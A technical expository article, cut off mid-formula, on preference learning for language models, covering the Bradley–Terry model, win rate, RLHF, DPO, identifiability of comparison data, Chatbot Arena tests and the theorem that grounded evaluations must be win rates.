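# The argument that win rate is the only evaluation preference data alone can support

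## Pairwise preference data and three ways to train on it

Preference learning trains a generative model, such as a chatbot's language model, on records of which of two outputs people preferred. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that any score for the model that is consistent with both the annotators' preferences and the frequency of each output in the data must be a form of win rate. A win rate is, roughly, how often people would pick the model's output over an opponent's. Developers also track other numbers, such as the training loss, but by this argument a lower loss counts as progress only to the extent that it raises the win rate. The theorem applies to evaluations that meet these two conditions. It leaves open what else a statistician could estimate from the same data, and whether a model with a high win rate has learned what people value.

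### How a comparison comes about

A single comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. The data collector chooses the pool of prompts and the model or models that write the responses, then samples from both. The annotators supply only the label. Zhang and Ranganath start from this sampling process and also distinguish what the user specifies from what the environment supplies. Using a different model changes which responses are compared and how often, but it does not change the annotators' preferences.

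*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the well-known preference dataset behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It had about 33,000 training prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the annotators. For each prompt, an annotator ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Most of the responses came from models that OpenAI had already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and rankings, and those who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say the data reflect the preferences of a specific group, mostly the annotators and researchers, and not broader "human values".

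Other projects collect their labels differently. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows one interface with a button for ties and another with an eight-point scale that doesn't allow them. The developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each grade to a binary label before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is often incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternative shown. A program can label some pairs too, for example by checking two answers to a mathematics problem and marking the correct one as preferred. Practitioners like to take responses from the model they are about to train, or a closely related one, because data from unrelated models tends to work less well.

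### Preference probabilities and the Bradley–Terry model

Annotators disagree, and the same annotator may choose differently on different occasions, so preferences are naturally described by probabilities. The preference probability of one response over another is the chance that an annotator shown both for a given prompt picks the first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines it similarly, as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers the first response to the second. The conditional preference distribution is the full set of these probabilities, for every prompt and every pair of responses compared in the data.

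For example, a single prompt might have three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. Annotators pick *a* over *b* with probability 0.9, and *b* over *c* with probability 0.6. The two probabilities for each pair must sum to 1, so annotators pick *b* over *a* with probability 0.1 and *c* over *b* with probability 0.4. When a response is compared with itself, the two probabilities are also equal, so each is 0.5.

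The probability that annotators prefer *a* to *c* is still undetermined, and they might in principle even favour *c*. The usual way to determine it in this field is to assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is easiest to state using the logit function. The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of about 2.197, a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a probability of 0.1 has a logit of about −2.197. The logistic function is the inverse of the logit and turns any real number back into a probability.

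Under the Bradley–Terry model, each response has a score, and the probability that one response is preferred to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equivalently, the logit of that probability is the difference in scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and its formal statement to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Statisticians have long used the model in sports, where the scores represent players' strengths.

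Only differences matter, so *c* can have a score of 0. Then *b* has a score of ln(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.405, and *a* sits 2.197 above *b*, at about 2.603. The difference between *a* and *c* is therefore 2.603. In odds the sum is simpler: 9 to 1 times 1.5 to 1 is 13.5 to 1, and

P(*a* over *c*) = 13.5 / 14.5 ≈ 0.931.

Three responses form three pairs. In general, each pair could have any preference probability, but under Bradley–Terry two of the probabilities determine the third. Ten responses form 45 pairs, which the model describes with nine free numbers. However, as Fang and colleagues explain, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which people favour *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*.

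### Win rate

A model rarely gives the same response every time, so a score for the model has to average over what it produces. Win rate does this on both sides. Draw one response from the model and one from an opponent distribution (the responses that the model is up against), look up the preference probability of the model's response over the opponent's, and average over many such draws and over prompts. In symbols, for a single prompt,

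win rate = Σ model(*y*) × opponent(*y′*) × P(*y* over *y′*),

where the sum runs over every pair of responses *y* and *y′*. The definition needs preference probabilities and no scores. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes this explicit: one can estimate a win rate without the Bradley–Terry model, provided the data determine the preference probabilities for the pairs that come up.

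A win rate is defined against a particular opponent. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When they gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt, the same InstructGPT model's win rate fell to 71%.

In the three-response example, the opponent is the starting model, meaning the model before preference training (many papers call it the reference policy). It produces *a* with probability 0.1, *b* with 0.5 and *c* with 0.4. The best response, *a*, is therefore also the rarest, which affects any data collected by sampling pairs from the model. About 40% of the pairs will compare *b* with *c*, 10% *a* with *b*, and 8% *a* with *c*. The other 42% will be pairs of identical responses, a share this high only because the example has just three responses.

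Each response has an average preference probability against this opponent. For *a* it is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.931 ≈ 0.872,

where the first term covers the draws in which *a* meets itself. The table gives the same calculation for all three.

| Response | Starting model's probability | Preferred over *a* | Preferred over *b* | Preferred over *c* | Average against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
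| *a* | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.872 |
| *b* | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
| *c* | 0.4 | 0.069 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.407 |

To get the win rate of any model against the starting model, weight the last column by how often that model produces each response. For the starting model itself this gives

0.1 × 0.872 + 0.5 × 0.500 + 0.4 × 0.407 ≈ 0.5.

Any starting model has a win rate of 0.5 against itself, because each pair of responses is equally likely to appear in either order and the preference probabilities for the two orders sum to 1. A win rate above 0.5 against the starting model is therefore an improvement on it, as judged by the annotators.

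If training moves the model's probabilities for *a*, *b* and *c* to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its win rate rises to about 0.668. The highest possible win rate is 0.872, for a model that always produces *a*. This is below 1 partly because annotators sometimes pick *b* or *c* over *a*, and partly because the opponent sometimes produces *a* too.

### Distance from the starting model

Developers seldom want to push a model all the way to one response. They usually measure how far it has moved by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence for short. For one prompt it is

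KL = Σ model(*y*) × ln( model(*y*) / start(*y*) ),

the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the log of how much more likely each has become. It is 0 when nothing has changed. For the model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it comes to about 0.513, and for the model that always produces *a* it is ln 10, about 2.303, because *a* has become ten times as likely as before.

### Three ways to train

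Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons in two stages. The developer first fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, so that differences in reward match the annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to raise its average reward minus a penalty, which is a weight β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model. With the exact scores from the example as rewards and β set to 1, the starting model scores 0.463 on this objective, the model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.910, and the model that always produces *a* scores 0.300. With β set to 0.1, the model that always produces *a* scores highest of the three. Zhang and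 Ranganath classify RLHF as directly optimising a form of win rate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model can serve as a reward. DPO trains directly on the recorded comparisons, raising the probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It needs no fresh samples from the model during training, so it takes less compute and is simpler to run. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective as RLHF, but Zhang and Ranganath do not count it as win-rate optimisation, because its loss can fall without the win rate rising.

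Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses is the simplest of the three methods. The developer discards the rejected response in each pair and trains the model to make the chosen one more likely. The term "supervised fine-tuning" more often refers to training on human demonstrations, which usually comes before any comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues use the method to build a stand-in for the starting model when the one that generated the data is not available. It can raise the win rate, since chosen responses are on average better than the ones they beat. But it gives the same weight to a response that narrowly beat a poor rival as to one that easily beat a good rival, and Zhang and Ranganath do not count it as win-rate optimisation either.

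## What comparison data determine statistically

RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning all use records consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. More records reduce sampling error, but some questions can't be answered with any number of them. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the distribution of the observed data determines its value. For example, a survey that asks couples only for their combined income identifies the average combined income, but not the average income of the older partner, however many couples respond.

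### The conditional preference distribution

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, take the distribution of these records as their starting point and ask what it contains. They write P(*x*, *y*, *y′*) for the probability that a record has prompt *x*, chosen response *y* and rejected response *y′*. Bayes' rule then gives the preference probability for any two different responses:

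P(*y* over *y′* given *x*) = P(*x*, *y*, *y′*) / (P(*x*, *y*, *y′*) + P(*x*, *y′*, *y*)).

For each compared pair of responses, one can calculate the share of records in which annotators chose *y*. These shares give the conditional preference distribution, so the data identify it.

In the three-response example, 10% of the comparisons are between *a* and *b*. Annotators pick *a* nine times in ten, so 9% of all records have *a* chosen over *b* and 1% have the reverse, and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. Another 40% of the comparisons are between *b* and *c*, split into 24% and 16%, and 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6. How often a pair appears cancels out in the division, so showing *a* and *b* to the same annotators five times as often would give a more precise estimate of the same 0.9.

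This calculation doesn't use scores or the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also stresses that the data identify these aggregate probabilities even when the usual models are wrong, although different hidden causes of disagreement can produce the same probabilities. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons also cannot identify correlations between responses, such as whether people who like one response tend to like another. Asking people to pick the best of three responses is enough to recover these correlations.

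### Pairs that nobody compared

For a pair that never appears in the data, the formula gives 0 / 0. If the collector only shows *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, the earlier figure of 0.931 for *a* over *c* depends entirely on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and the true probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

The gap carries over to win rates. If *q* is the unknown probability, the average preference probability of *a* against the starting model is

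0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × *q* = 0.5 + 0.4*q*.

A model that always produces *a* could therefore have a win rate anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. It might be no better than the starting model or much better, and collecting more labels on the same two pairs would not show which.

Most language-model preference data cover only a handful of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. Training also changes what the model writes, so many of its later responses are not in the data. Even win rate is identified only if the compared pairs cover what the model and its opponent produce. In practice, developers fill the gap with a reward model, which extends scores from the responses in the data to similar ones. This requires a further assumption about which responses count as similar.

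Pukdee and colleagues studied how much coverage matters on real datasets. They trained four simple reward models, one on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. Each model was a single linear layer on top of fixed text representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with labels from another reward model. They also calculated each training set's "connectivity", which measures how well the training comparisons determine score differences between the test responses.

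The two training sets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity and gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP had the highest connectivity and gave 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%. They had less connectivity than SHP but larger gaps between scores, which make a small error less likely to reverse the order of two responses. This is fairly weak evidence that connectivity caused the differences, because there are only four datasets and they differ in more than coverage.

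### When Bradley–Terry scores exist

The Bradley–Terry model can fill in a missing pair because it restricts what the preference probabilities can be. Pukdee and colleagues state the restriction as a condition on ratios. It must be possible to give every response a positive strength *s* such that, for every compared pair,

P(*x*, *y*, *y′*) / P(*x*, *y′*, *y*) = *s*(*x*, *y*) / *s*(*x*, *y′*).

The left-hand side is the odds that annotators prefer *y* to *y′*. In the example, strengths of 13.5 for *a*, 1.5 for *b* and 1 for *c* give the right odds for all three pairs, which are 9 to 1 for *a* over *b*, 1.5 to 1 for *b* over *c* and 13.5 to 1 for *a* over *c*. The scores are the logarithms of the strengths.

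Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an equivalent condition that is easier to check: scores exist if and only if the logits around every loop of compared pairs sum to zero. Going from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a* gives 2.197 + 0.405 − 2.603, which is zero apart from rounding. If annotators preferred *a* to *c* only 80% of the time, the last term would be −1.386, the total would be 1.216, and no scores could reproduce all three probabilities.

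When the collector compares only *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, the comparisons form no loop, and some set of scores fits whatever the annotators choose. The data then cannot contradict the Bradley–Terry model, even though the predicted win rate of *a* against *c* comes entirely from the model. The same is true of a dataset with one pair per prompt, if the reward model can score each response independently.

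Since only differences between scores matter, the data determine the scores only up to an additive constant, which can differ for each prompt. If a response to one prompt scores 2.6 and a response to another scores 1.1, that isn't evidence that people like the first response more. If the responses to a single prompt fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, each group has its own arbitrary constant.

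Pukdee and colleagues also connect the condition to how the records arise. If the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt are drawn independently from two different distributions, Bradley–Terry scores always exist. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the chosen responses to its probability among the rejected ones. For example, suppose the responses *a*, *b* and *c* have probabilities 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 among the chosen responses, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 among the rejected ones. The ratios are 5.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing 5.4 by 0.6 gives odds of 9 to 1 for *a* over *b*, and the odds for the other two pairs are also the same as before.

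A developer can make the chosen and rejected responses independent by using a good model to write all the chosen ones and a bad model to write all the rejected ones. Producing each chosen response by editing the rejected one can break this independence. Conversely, if preferences fit Bradley–Terry, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities, but the winners and losers in the actual dataset may be dependent. In the running example, a label picks the winner and loser from two draws from the starting model, and they are not independent even though the scores fit exactly.

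### What a wrong model converges to

Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model whether or not scores exist. The training loss for a reward model is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it breaks up as

loss = *C* + *Z* × average KL(true preference probability, fitted preference probability).

Here *C* does not depend on the scores, and *Z* is the share of records that compare two different responses. The KL divergence is defined as before, but over the two possible outcomes of a single comparison. The average is over compared pairs, weighted by how often each appears. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, training can reduce the average to zero, and with enough data it recovers the correct probability for every compared pair. If the model is wrong, training returns the closest approximation that scores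 allow, and which approximation is closest depends on the weights.

The effect is clearest with a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses Condorcet's classic example. A third of people rank three responses *d*, *e*, *f*, a third rank them *e*, *f*, *d*, and a third rank them *f*, *d*, *e*. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer *d* to *e*, two thirds prefer *e* to *f*, and two thirds prefer *f* to *d*. Each of these majorities has a logit of 0.693, so the logits around the loop add up to 2.079. Differences between scores would add up to zero, so no scores fit.

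If the collector compares the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. It predicts an even split on every pair and loses the two-thirds majorities completely. If 80% of the comparisons are between *d* and *e*, and 10% are on each of the other pairs, the fit changes:

| Pair | Share of comparisons | True preference probability | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
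| *d* over *e* | 80% | 0.667 | 0.637 |
| *e* over *f* | 10% | 0.667 | 0.430 |
| *f* over *d* | 10% | 0.667 | 0.430 |

The fitted scores now rank *d* first, *f* second and *e* last, which reverses the majority on two of the three pairs. If the collector assigns the 80% to *e* and *f* instead, *e* comes first. The annotators and the conditional preference distribution are the same in each case, so the ranking changes only because the choice of pairs does.

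Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation with 16 possible responses. They altered a set of preferences so that no scores could reproduce it, but left its closest Bradley–Terry approximation unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, the scores learned from either set came close to that approximation. The average error in the preference probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences but only to 6.6 for the altered ones. The theorem implies that part of the 6.6-point error would remain even with unlimited data.

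### Whether real preferences fit

A cycle of majorities rules out more than the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues consider a weaker requirement, that a score put the majority's choice higher in each pair, by any amount. They prove that, when no pair is tied, such a score exists exactly when there is no cycle. They also prove that, in a standard model of random rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. This result concerns majorities within a panel of fixed size. The preference probabilities in the population from which their model draws the panel satisfy Bradley–Terry exactly, so the result does not show that Bradley–Terry fails for that population.

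Better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models. The site gives each model one Bradley–Terry score. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether these scores predict head-to-head results, using 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They were looking for a failure that choice theorists have expected since the 1960s, in which people compare two near-copies on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more consistently than its overall appeal would suggest.

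Before looking at any votes, Bakshi and colleagues labelled each pair of models as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted the scores together with a multiplier for each kind of relationship, so that

logit of the preference probability = multiplier × difference in scores.

Unrelated pairs have a multiplier of 1 by definition, and under Bradley–Terry all other pairs would too. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% win rate to 76%. The main analysis used 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs, leaving out ties. A separate check compared each pair's direct results with the results implied by their shared opponents. A slope of 1 means the two agree.

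| Relationship | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | Slope of direct on implied results | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated | 1 (by definition) | 0.99 | 1 (by definition) |

Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, more than the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. The 2025 data come from a later release with 53 newer models and far fewer votes. Its multipliers are jointly different from 1 (*p* = 0.004), but no single multiplier is convincingly different from 1. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the main multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

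Xing ran a broader test on a smaller set of Arena votes, covering 32 models, without labelling which models were related. He measured how much of the variation in the logits is cyclic, which no set of scores can capture. The share was 4.2%, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone, and he rejected the single-score model at *p* = 0.008. He suggests that the cause is annotators paying less attention to some comparisons than to others. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this explanation fits the results for related models poorly. It implies that votes should be less decisive for pairs that are hard to tell apart, but votes between near-copies are more decisive.

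When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for related models, the leaderboard hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.9999), mostly because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one.

The failure of the Bradley–Terry pattern is well supported for scores of whole models but still unsettled for the scores that reward models give individual responses. Arena scores a model across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores a response to one prompt, and averaging over prompts can break the pattern even if it holds for each prompt. Bakshi and colleagues found signs of this in a further experiment, in which four language models judged sets of two or three answers to 200 prompts. Under Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available.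 Adding a near-copy of one answer shifted the log-odds by 0.10 when they pooled the prompts, but by only 0.03 within prompts, with an interval that includes zero. In human comparisons of summaries, pairs written by the same model had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect did not hold up in the training portion of the data alone.

Language models' own choices also don't fit a single score. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to make repeated pairwise choices and, in nearly all cases, rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from a single ordering plus random noise. A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better, much as in Condorcet's example.

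### Win rate among the identified summaries

None of these failures affects the identification of the preference probabilities. Once the data cover the relevant pairs, they also identify anything calculated from those probabilities, such as win rate against a given opponent. They also determine whether one response beats every other by a majority. Liu and colleagues call this a Condorcet winning response. In their example, three of four responses form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, with probabilities of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent these preferences, but the majority winner is still well defined.

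The two summaries can favour different responses. In an example from Xing, with responses renamed *u*, *v* and *w*, annotators prefer *u* to *v* with probability 0.599, *u* to *w* with probability 0.599, and *v* to *w* with probability 0.881, so *u* is the majority winner. But *v* has a higher average preference probability than *u* (0.594 against 0.566) when the opponent produces each response a third of the time, because annotators prefer *v* to *w* so often. A model that always produces *v* therefore has a higher win rate against this opponent than one that always produces *u*. Xing counts ranking *v* above *u* as an error, but only because his example assumes that *u* is better. The preference probabilities don't determine which summary a developer should care about.

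The theorem of Zhang and Ranganath covers only evaluations that meet its two conditions, so it does not show that win rate is the only quantity that comparison data identify. For example, a developer could score a model by the probability that it produces the majority winner. The data identify this score whenever they cover the relevant pairs and a majority winner exists, but it is not a form of win rate. It fails the theorem's conditions because, when a model and an opponent each give one fixed response, the score does not always rise with the probability that the model's response is preferred.

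## The theorem that two conditions leave only win rate

The theorem in Zhang and Ranganath is about scores computed from a distribution of prompts, a model, and an opponent distribution, with the annotators' preference probabilities held fixed. Many formulas could produce such a score. Definition 3.2 places two conditions on the formula, preference-consistency and prevalence-consistency, and Proposition 3.3 shows that only win rates meet both.

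### The two conditions

Preference-consistency covers the case where there is nothing to average. There is one prompt *x*, the model always gives the response *y*, and the opponent always gives *y′*. The score must then be

score(*x*, *y*, *y′*) = *h*( P(*y* over *y′* given *x*) ),

where *h* is a strictly increasing function. In other words, a higher preference probability always gives a higher score, and equal preference probabilities give equal scores, whatever the prompt and the responses. In the three-response example, a model that always produces *a* against an opponent that always produces *b* must score *h*(0.9), and a model that always produces *c* must score *h*(0.4). If *h* leaves probabilities unchanged, these are 0.9 and 0.4. If *h* is the logit, they are 2.197 and −0.405.

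Prevalence-consistency covers everything else. It requires the score to be linear in mixtures of prompts, of model outputs and of opponent outputs, so that the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts:

score(prompts, model, opponent) = Σ prompts(*x*) × score(*x*, model, opponent)

score(*x*, model, opponent) = Σ model(*y*) × score(*x*, *y*, opponent)

score(*x*, *y*, opponent) = Σ opponent(*y′*) × score(*x*, *y*, *y′*).

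Suppose a company sends 70% of its users, chosen at random, to a model that scores 0.6 and the other 30% to a model that scores 0.8. Prevalence-consistency means that the combined service must score 0.66, because a response should count in proportion to how often it occurs. The condition applies to the responses, not to the networks that produce them, so it does not constrain the score of a third network made by averaging the internal weights of the two.

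A score that meets both conditions is a grounded evaluation.

### The proof

Proposition 3.3 states that every grounded evaluation is an *h*-win rate, the average preference probability after each probability has passed through *h*:

score = Σ prompts(*x*) × model(*y*) × opponent(*y′*) × *h*( P(*y* over *y′* given *x*) ).

The proof in the paper's appendix is for discrete distributions, in which the prompts and responses can be listed. It starts with an arbitrary grounded evaluation. Linearity in prompts makes the score a weighted sum of scores on single prompts. Linearity in the model's outputs and in the opponent's outputs then breaks each of these into a weighted sum of scores for one prompt, one response and one opposing response. By preference-consistency, each of these scores equals *h* of a preference probability, and substituting this gives the formula.

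The appendix proves only this direction, but the converse is easy to check. When the prompt, the response and the opponent are all single items, the sum has one term, so an *h*-win rate is preference-consistent. It's also linear in each of the three distributions, because each appears in the formula only as a weight. The restriction to discrete distributions matters little for language models, since a cap on response length makes the number of possible responses finite. For continuous outputs, the sums become integrals, and linearity has to hold for those too.

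A small case shows the steps. Let the model produce *a* with probability 0.7 and *b* with probability 0.3, and let the opponent produce *b* with probability 0.6 and *c* with probability 0.4. Taking the model apart first gives

score = 0.7 × score(*a*, opponent) + 0.3 × score(*b*, opponent).

Taking the opponent apart gives four terms:

score = 0.42 × score(*a*, *b*) + 0.28 × score(*a*, *c*) + 0.18 × score(*b*, *b*) + 0.12 × score(*b*, *c*).

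If *h* leaves probabilities unchanged, the four scores are 0.9, 0.931, 0.5 and 0.6, and their weighted total is 0.801. Scoring the model against each of the opponent's responses separately and then averaging gives the same total. The model scores 0.78 against an opponent that always produces *b* and 0.832 against one that always produces *c*, and 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.832 = 0.801. With the logit as *h*, the same four weights give 1.700. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either *h*, and the choice of *h* and of opponent can change which model scores higher.

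*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* uses a score of this form, with *h* leaving probabilities unchanged. The paper concerns systems that write several responses and keep the one a reward model rates highest. It describes the distribution that supplied the second response in each stored comparison as a particularly convenient opponent. In the running example, a system that keeps the better of two responses from the starting model produces *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities 0.19, 0.65 and 0.16. Its win rate against the starting model is 0.556.

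### Scores that linearity excludes

Preference-consistency alone excludes little, because it applies only when each distribution contains a single item. Suppose the opponent always produces *b*, and consider models that produce only *a* or *c*. Each response then has a 0.9 or 0.4 probability of being preferred to *b*. Preference-consistency allows a developer to average these values, which gives the win rate, or to take their median or minimum. The developer could also draw two responses from the model, keep the lower value, and average over many such draws.

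| Model | Win rate | Median | Minimum | Weaker of two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always *c* | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| *a* 60%, *c* 40% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| *a* 90%, *c* 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Always *a* | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

All four scores agree on models that always give one response, so all four are preference-consistent. They differ on mixtures, and only the win rate is linear. Neither the median nor the minimum reflects the improvement from 60% to 90%.

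Still, someone might have good reasons to want one of the excluded scores. The operator of a medical chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones, or about the kinds of prompt it handles worst. If one model has win rates of 0.9 and 0.5 on two equally common kinds of prompt, and another has 0.65 on both, the first has the higher average (0.70 to 0.65) but the second has the better worst case (0.65 to 0.50). Training methods that treat alignment as a game are based on scoring a model against its toughest possible opponent, which also breaks linearity.

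A more elaborate worst-case objective appears in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which compares a regret-based method with a standard robust one. The standard method's objective is the model's average reward minus a constant δ times the largest probability the model gives to any single response. The penalty can be understood as protection against errors in the reward, because an adversary who can lower the rewards by a total of δ does the most damage by taking all of it from the reward of the model's most probable response. The paper shows that the best model under this objective splits its probability equally among some number of top-ranked responses.

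In the running example, with the Bradley–Terry scores as rewards and δ set to 2.5, a model that always produces *a* scores 0.103 and one that always produces *b* scores −2.095. A model that picks between them at random with equal probability scores 0.254, higher than either. Under linearity it would score −0.996, the average of the first two scores.

Variety has no value under a linear score either. Suppose that annotators prefer each of two poems to the opponent's poem with probability 0.8. A model that always writes the first poem, a model that always writes the second, and a model that writes each half the time all score *h*(0.8). A user who asks for a poem every day would probably prefer the third model, but it isn't clear that a score based on comparison data alone could account for this. Each annotator sees one pair, and the label doesn't record how much people would like to receive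 both poems over time. Even a score that rewards variety only for serving different tastes would depend on whether the people who like one response also like the other, and pairwise comparisons don't identify that.

Linearity also excludes the full RLHF objective, because the KL penalty is not linear in the model. With β set to 1, the starting model scored 0.463 and the model that always produces *a* scored 0.300. An equal mixture of the two has an average reward of 1.533 and a KL divergence of 0.626, so it scores 0.907, far above the two models' average score of 0.38. The average reward is linear, and it is the part of the objective that can count as a form of win rate. The penalty adds a preference for staying close to the starting model, which comes from the developer rather than the comparison data.

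### Scores that use other comparisons

Preference-consistency also means that when the model always gives *y* and the opponent always gives *y′*, the score can depend only on how people choose between those two responses, not on how either does against a third.

Sports ratings often break this rule. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes the Ratings Percentage Index, which was common in North American college sports until recently. A team's rating is one quarter its own win percentage, one half its opponents', and one quarter its opponents' opponents', so beating a team with a good record raises the rating more than beating a team with a poor one.

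Suppose a developer rates responses in this way, from data that compare *a* with *b* and *b* with *c* equally often. The win percentages are 90% for *a*, 35% for *b* and 40% for *c*. The only opponent of *a* is *b*, and the opponents of *b* have an average of 65%, so the rating of *a* is

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.65 ≈ 0.563.

If annotators come to prefer *b* to *c* with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, *b* rises to 50% and *c* falls to 10%. The rating of *a* rises to 0.600, although annotators choose between *a* and *b* as before. A preference-consistent score of *a* against *b* would not change.

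However, the condition allows evaluators to use third responses to estimate a preference probability. The same review explains that a rating of this type that starts from ratios of wins to losses converges on the Bradley–Terry scores when the results follow that model. A developer with few direct comparisons of *a* and *b* could sensibly use such scores to estimate how often people would choose *a*. This becomes a problem when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong and the indirect estimate replaces the direct result, as can happen with the related Chatbot Arena models that Bakshi and colleagues studied. A grounded evaluation of one of those Chatbot Arena models against another has to use the direct preferences.

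### Accuracy on stored comparisons

Running a new comparison costs money, so developers often test a model on comparisons they already have. One measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Another is reward accuracy, which uses DPO's reward instead of the model's probability. That reward is based on the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the starting model's.

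Zhang and Ranganath reject both as evaluations of a generative model. Both use only the order of two numbers, and the stored responses may be ones the model rarely gives. The running example shows how serious this problem can be. Its data consist of pairs produced by the starting model, excluding pairs of identical responses, and its win rates are measured against the starting model.

| Probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* | Ranking accuracy | Reward accuracy | Win rate |
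|---|---|---|---|
| 0.340, 0.335, 0.325 | 69.7% | 55.9% | 0.596 |
| 0.12, 0.49, 0.39 | 44.1% | 69.7% | 0.508 |
| 0.90, 0.04, 0.06 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 0.830 |

No model can exceed 69.7% on either accuracy measure, because annotators sometimes choose the less popular response. The model in the top row reaches this maximum for ranking accuracy while producing the three responses almost equally often. The model in the middle row reaches it for reward accuracy with a win rate barely above that of the starting model. The model in the bottom row has by far the highest win rate, but it ranks *c* above *b*, which lowers its accuracy on the most common pair in the data. This mistake matters little to a user, because the model produces *b* or *c* only a tenth of the time.

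Neither measure is linear in the model. An equal mixture of the models in the top two rows gives *a*, *b* and *c* probabilities of 0.23, 0.4125 and 0.3575, which put the responses in the order *b*, *c*, *a*. Its ranking accuracy is 44.1%, while the average for the two models is 56.9%.

Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, takes almost the opposite attitude to this kind of measure. Li starts from a distribution of pairs in which some reference has marked one response as preferred. The reference can be a group of people, a set of rules or a stronger model. The quantity of interest is

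*A* = P( the model's score for the preferred response > its score for the rejected one ),

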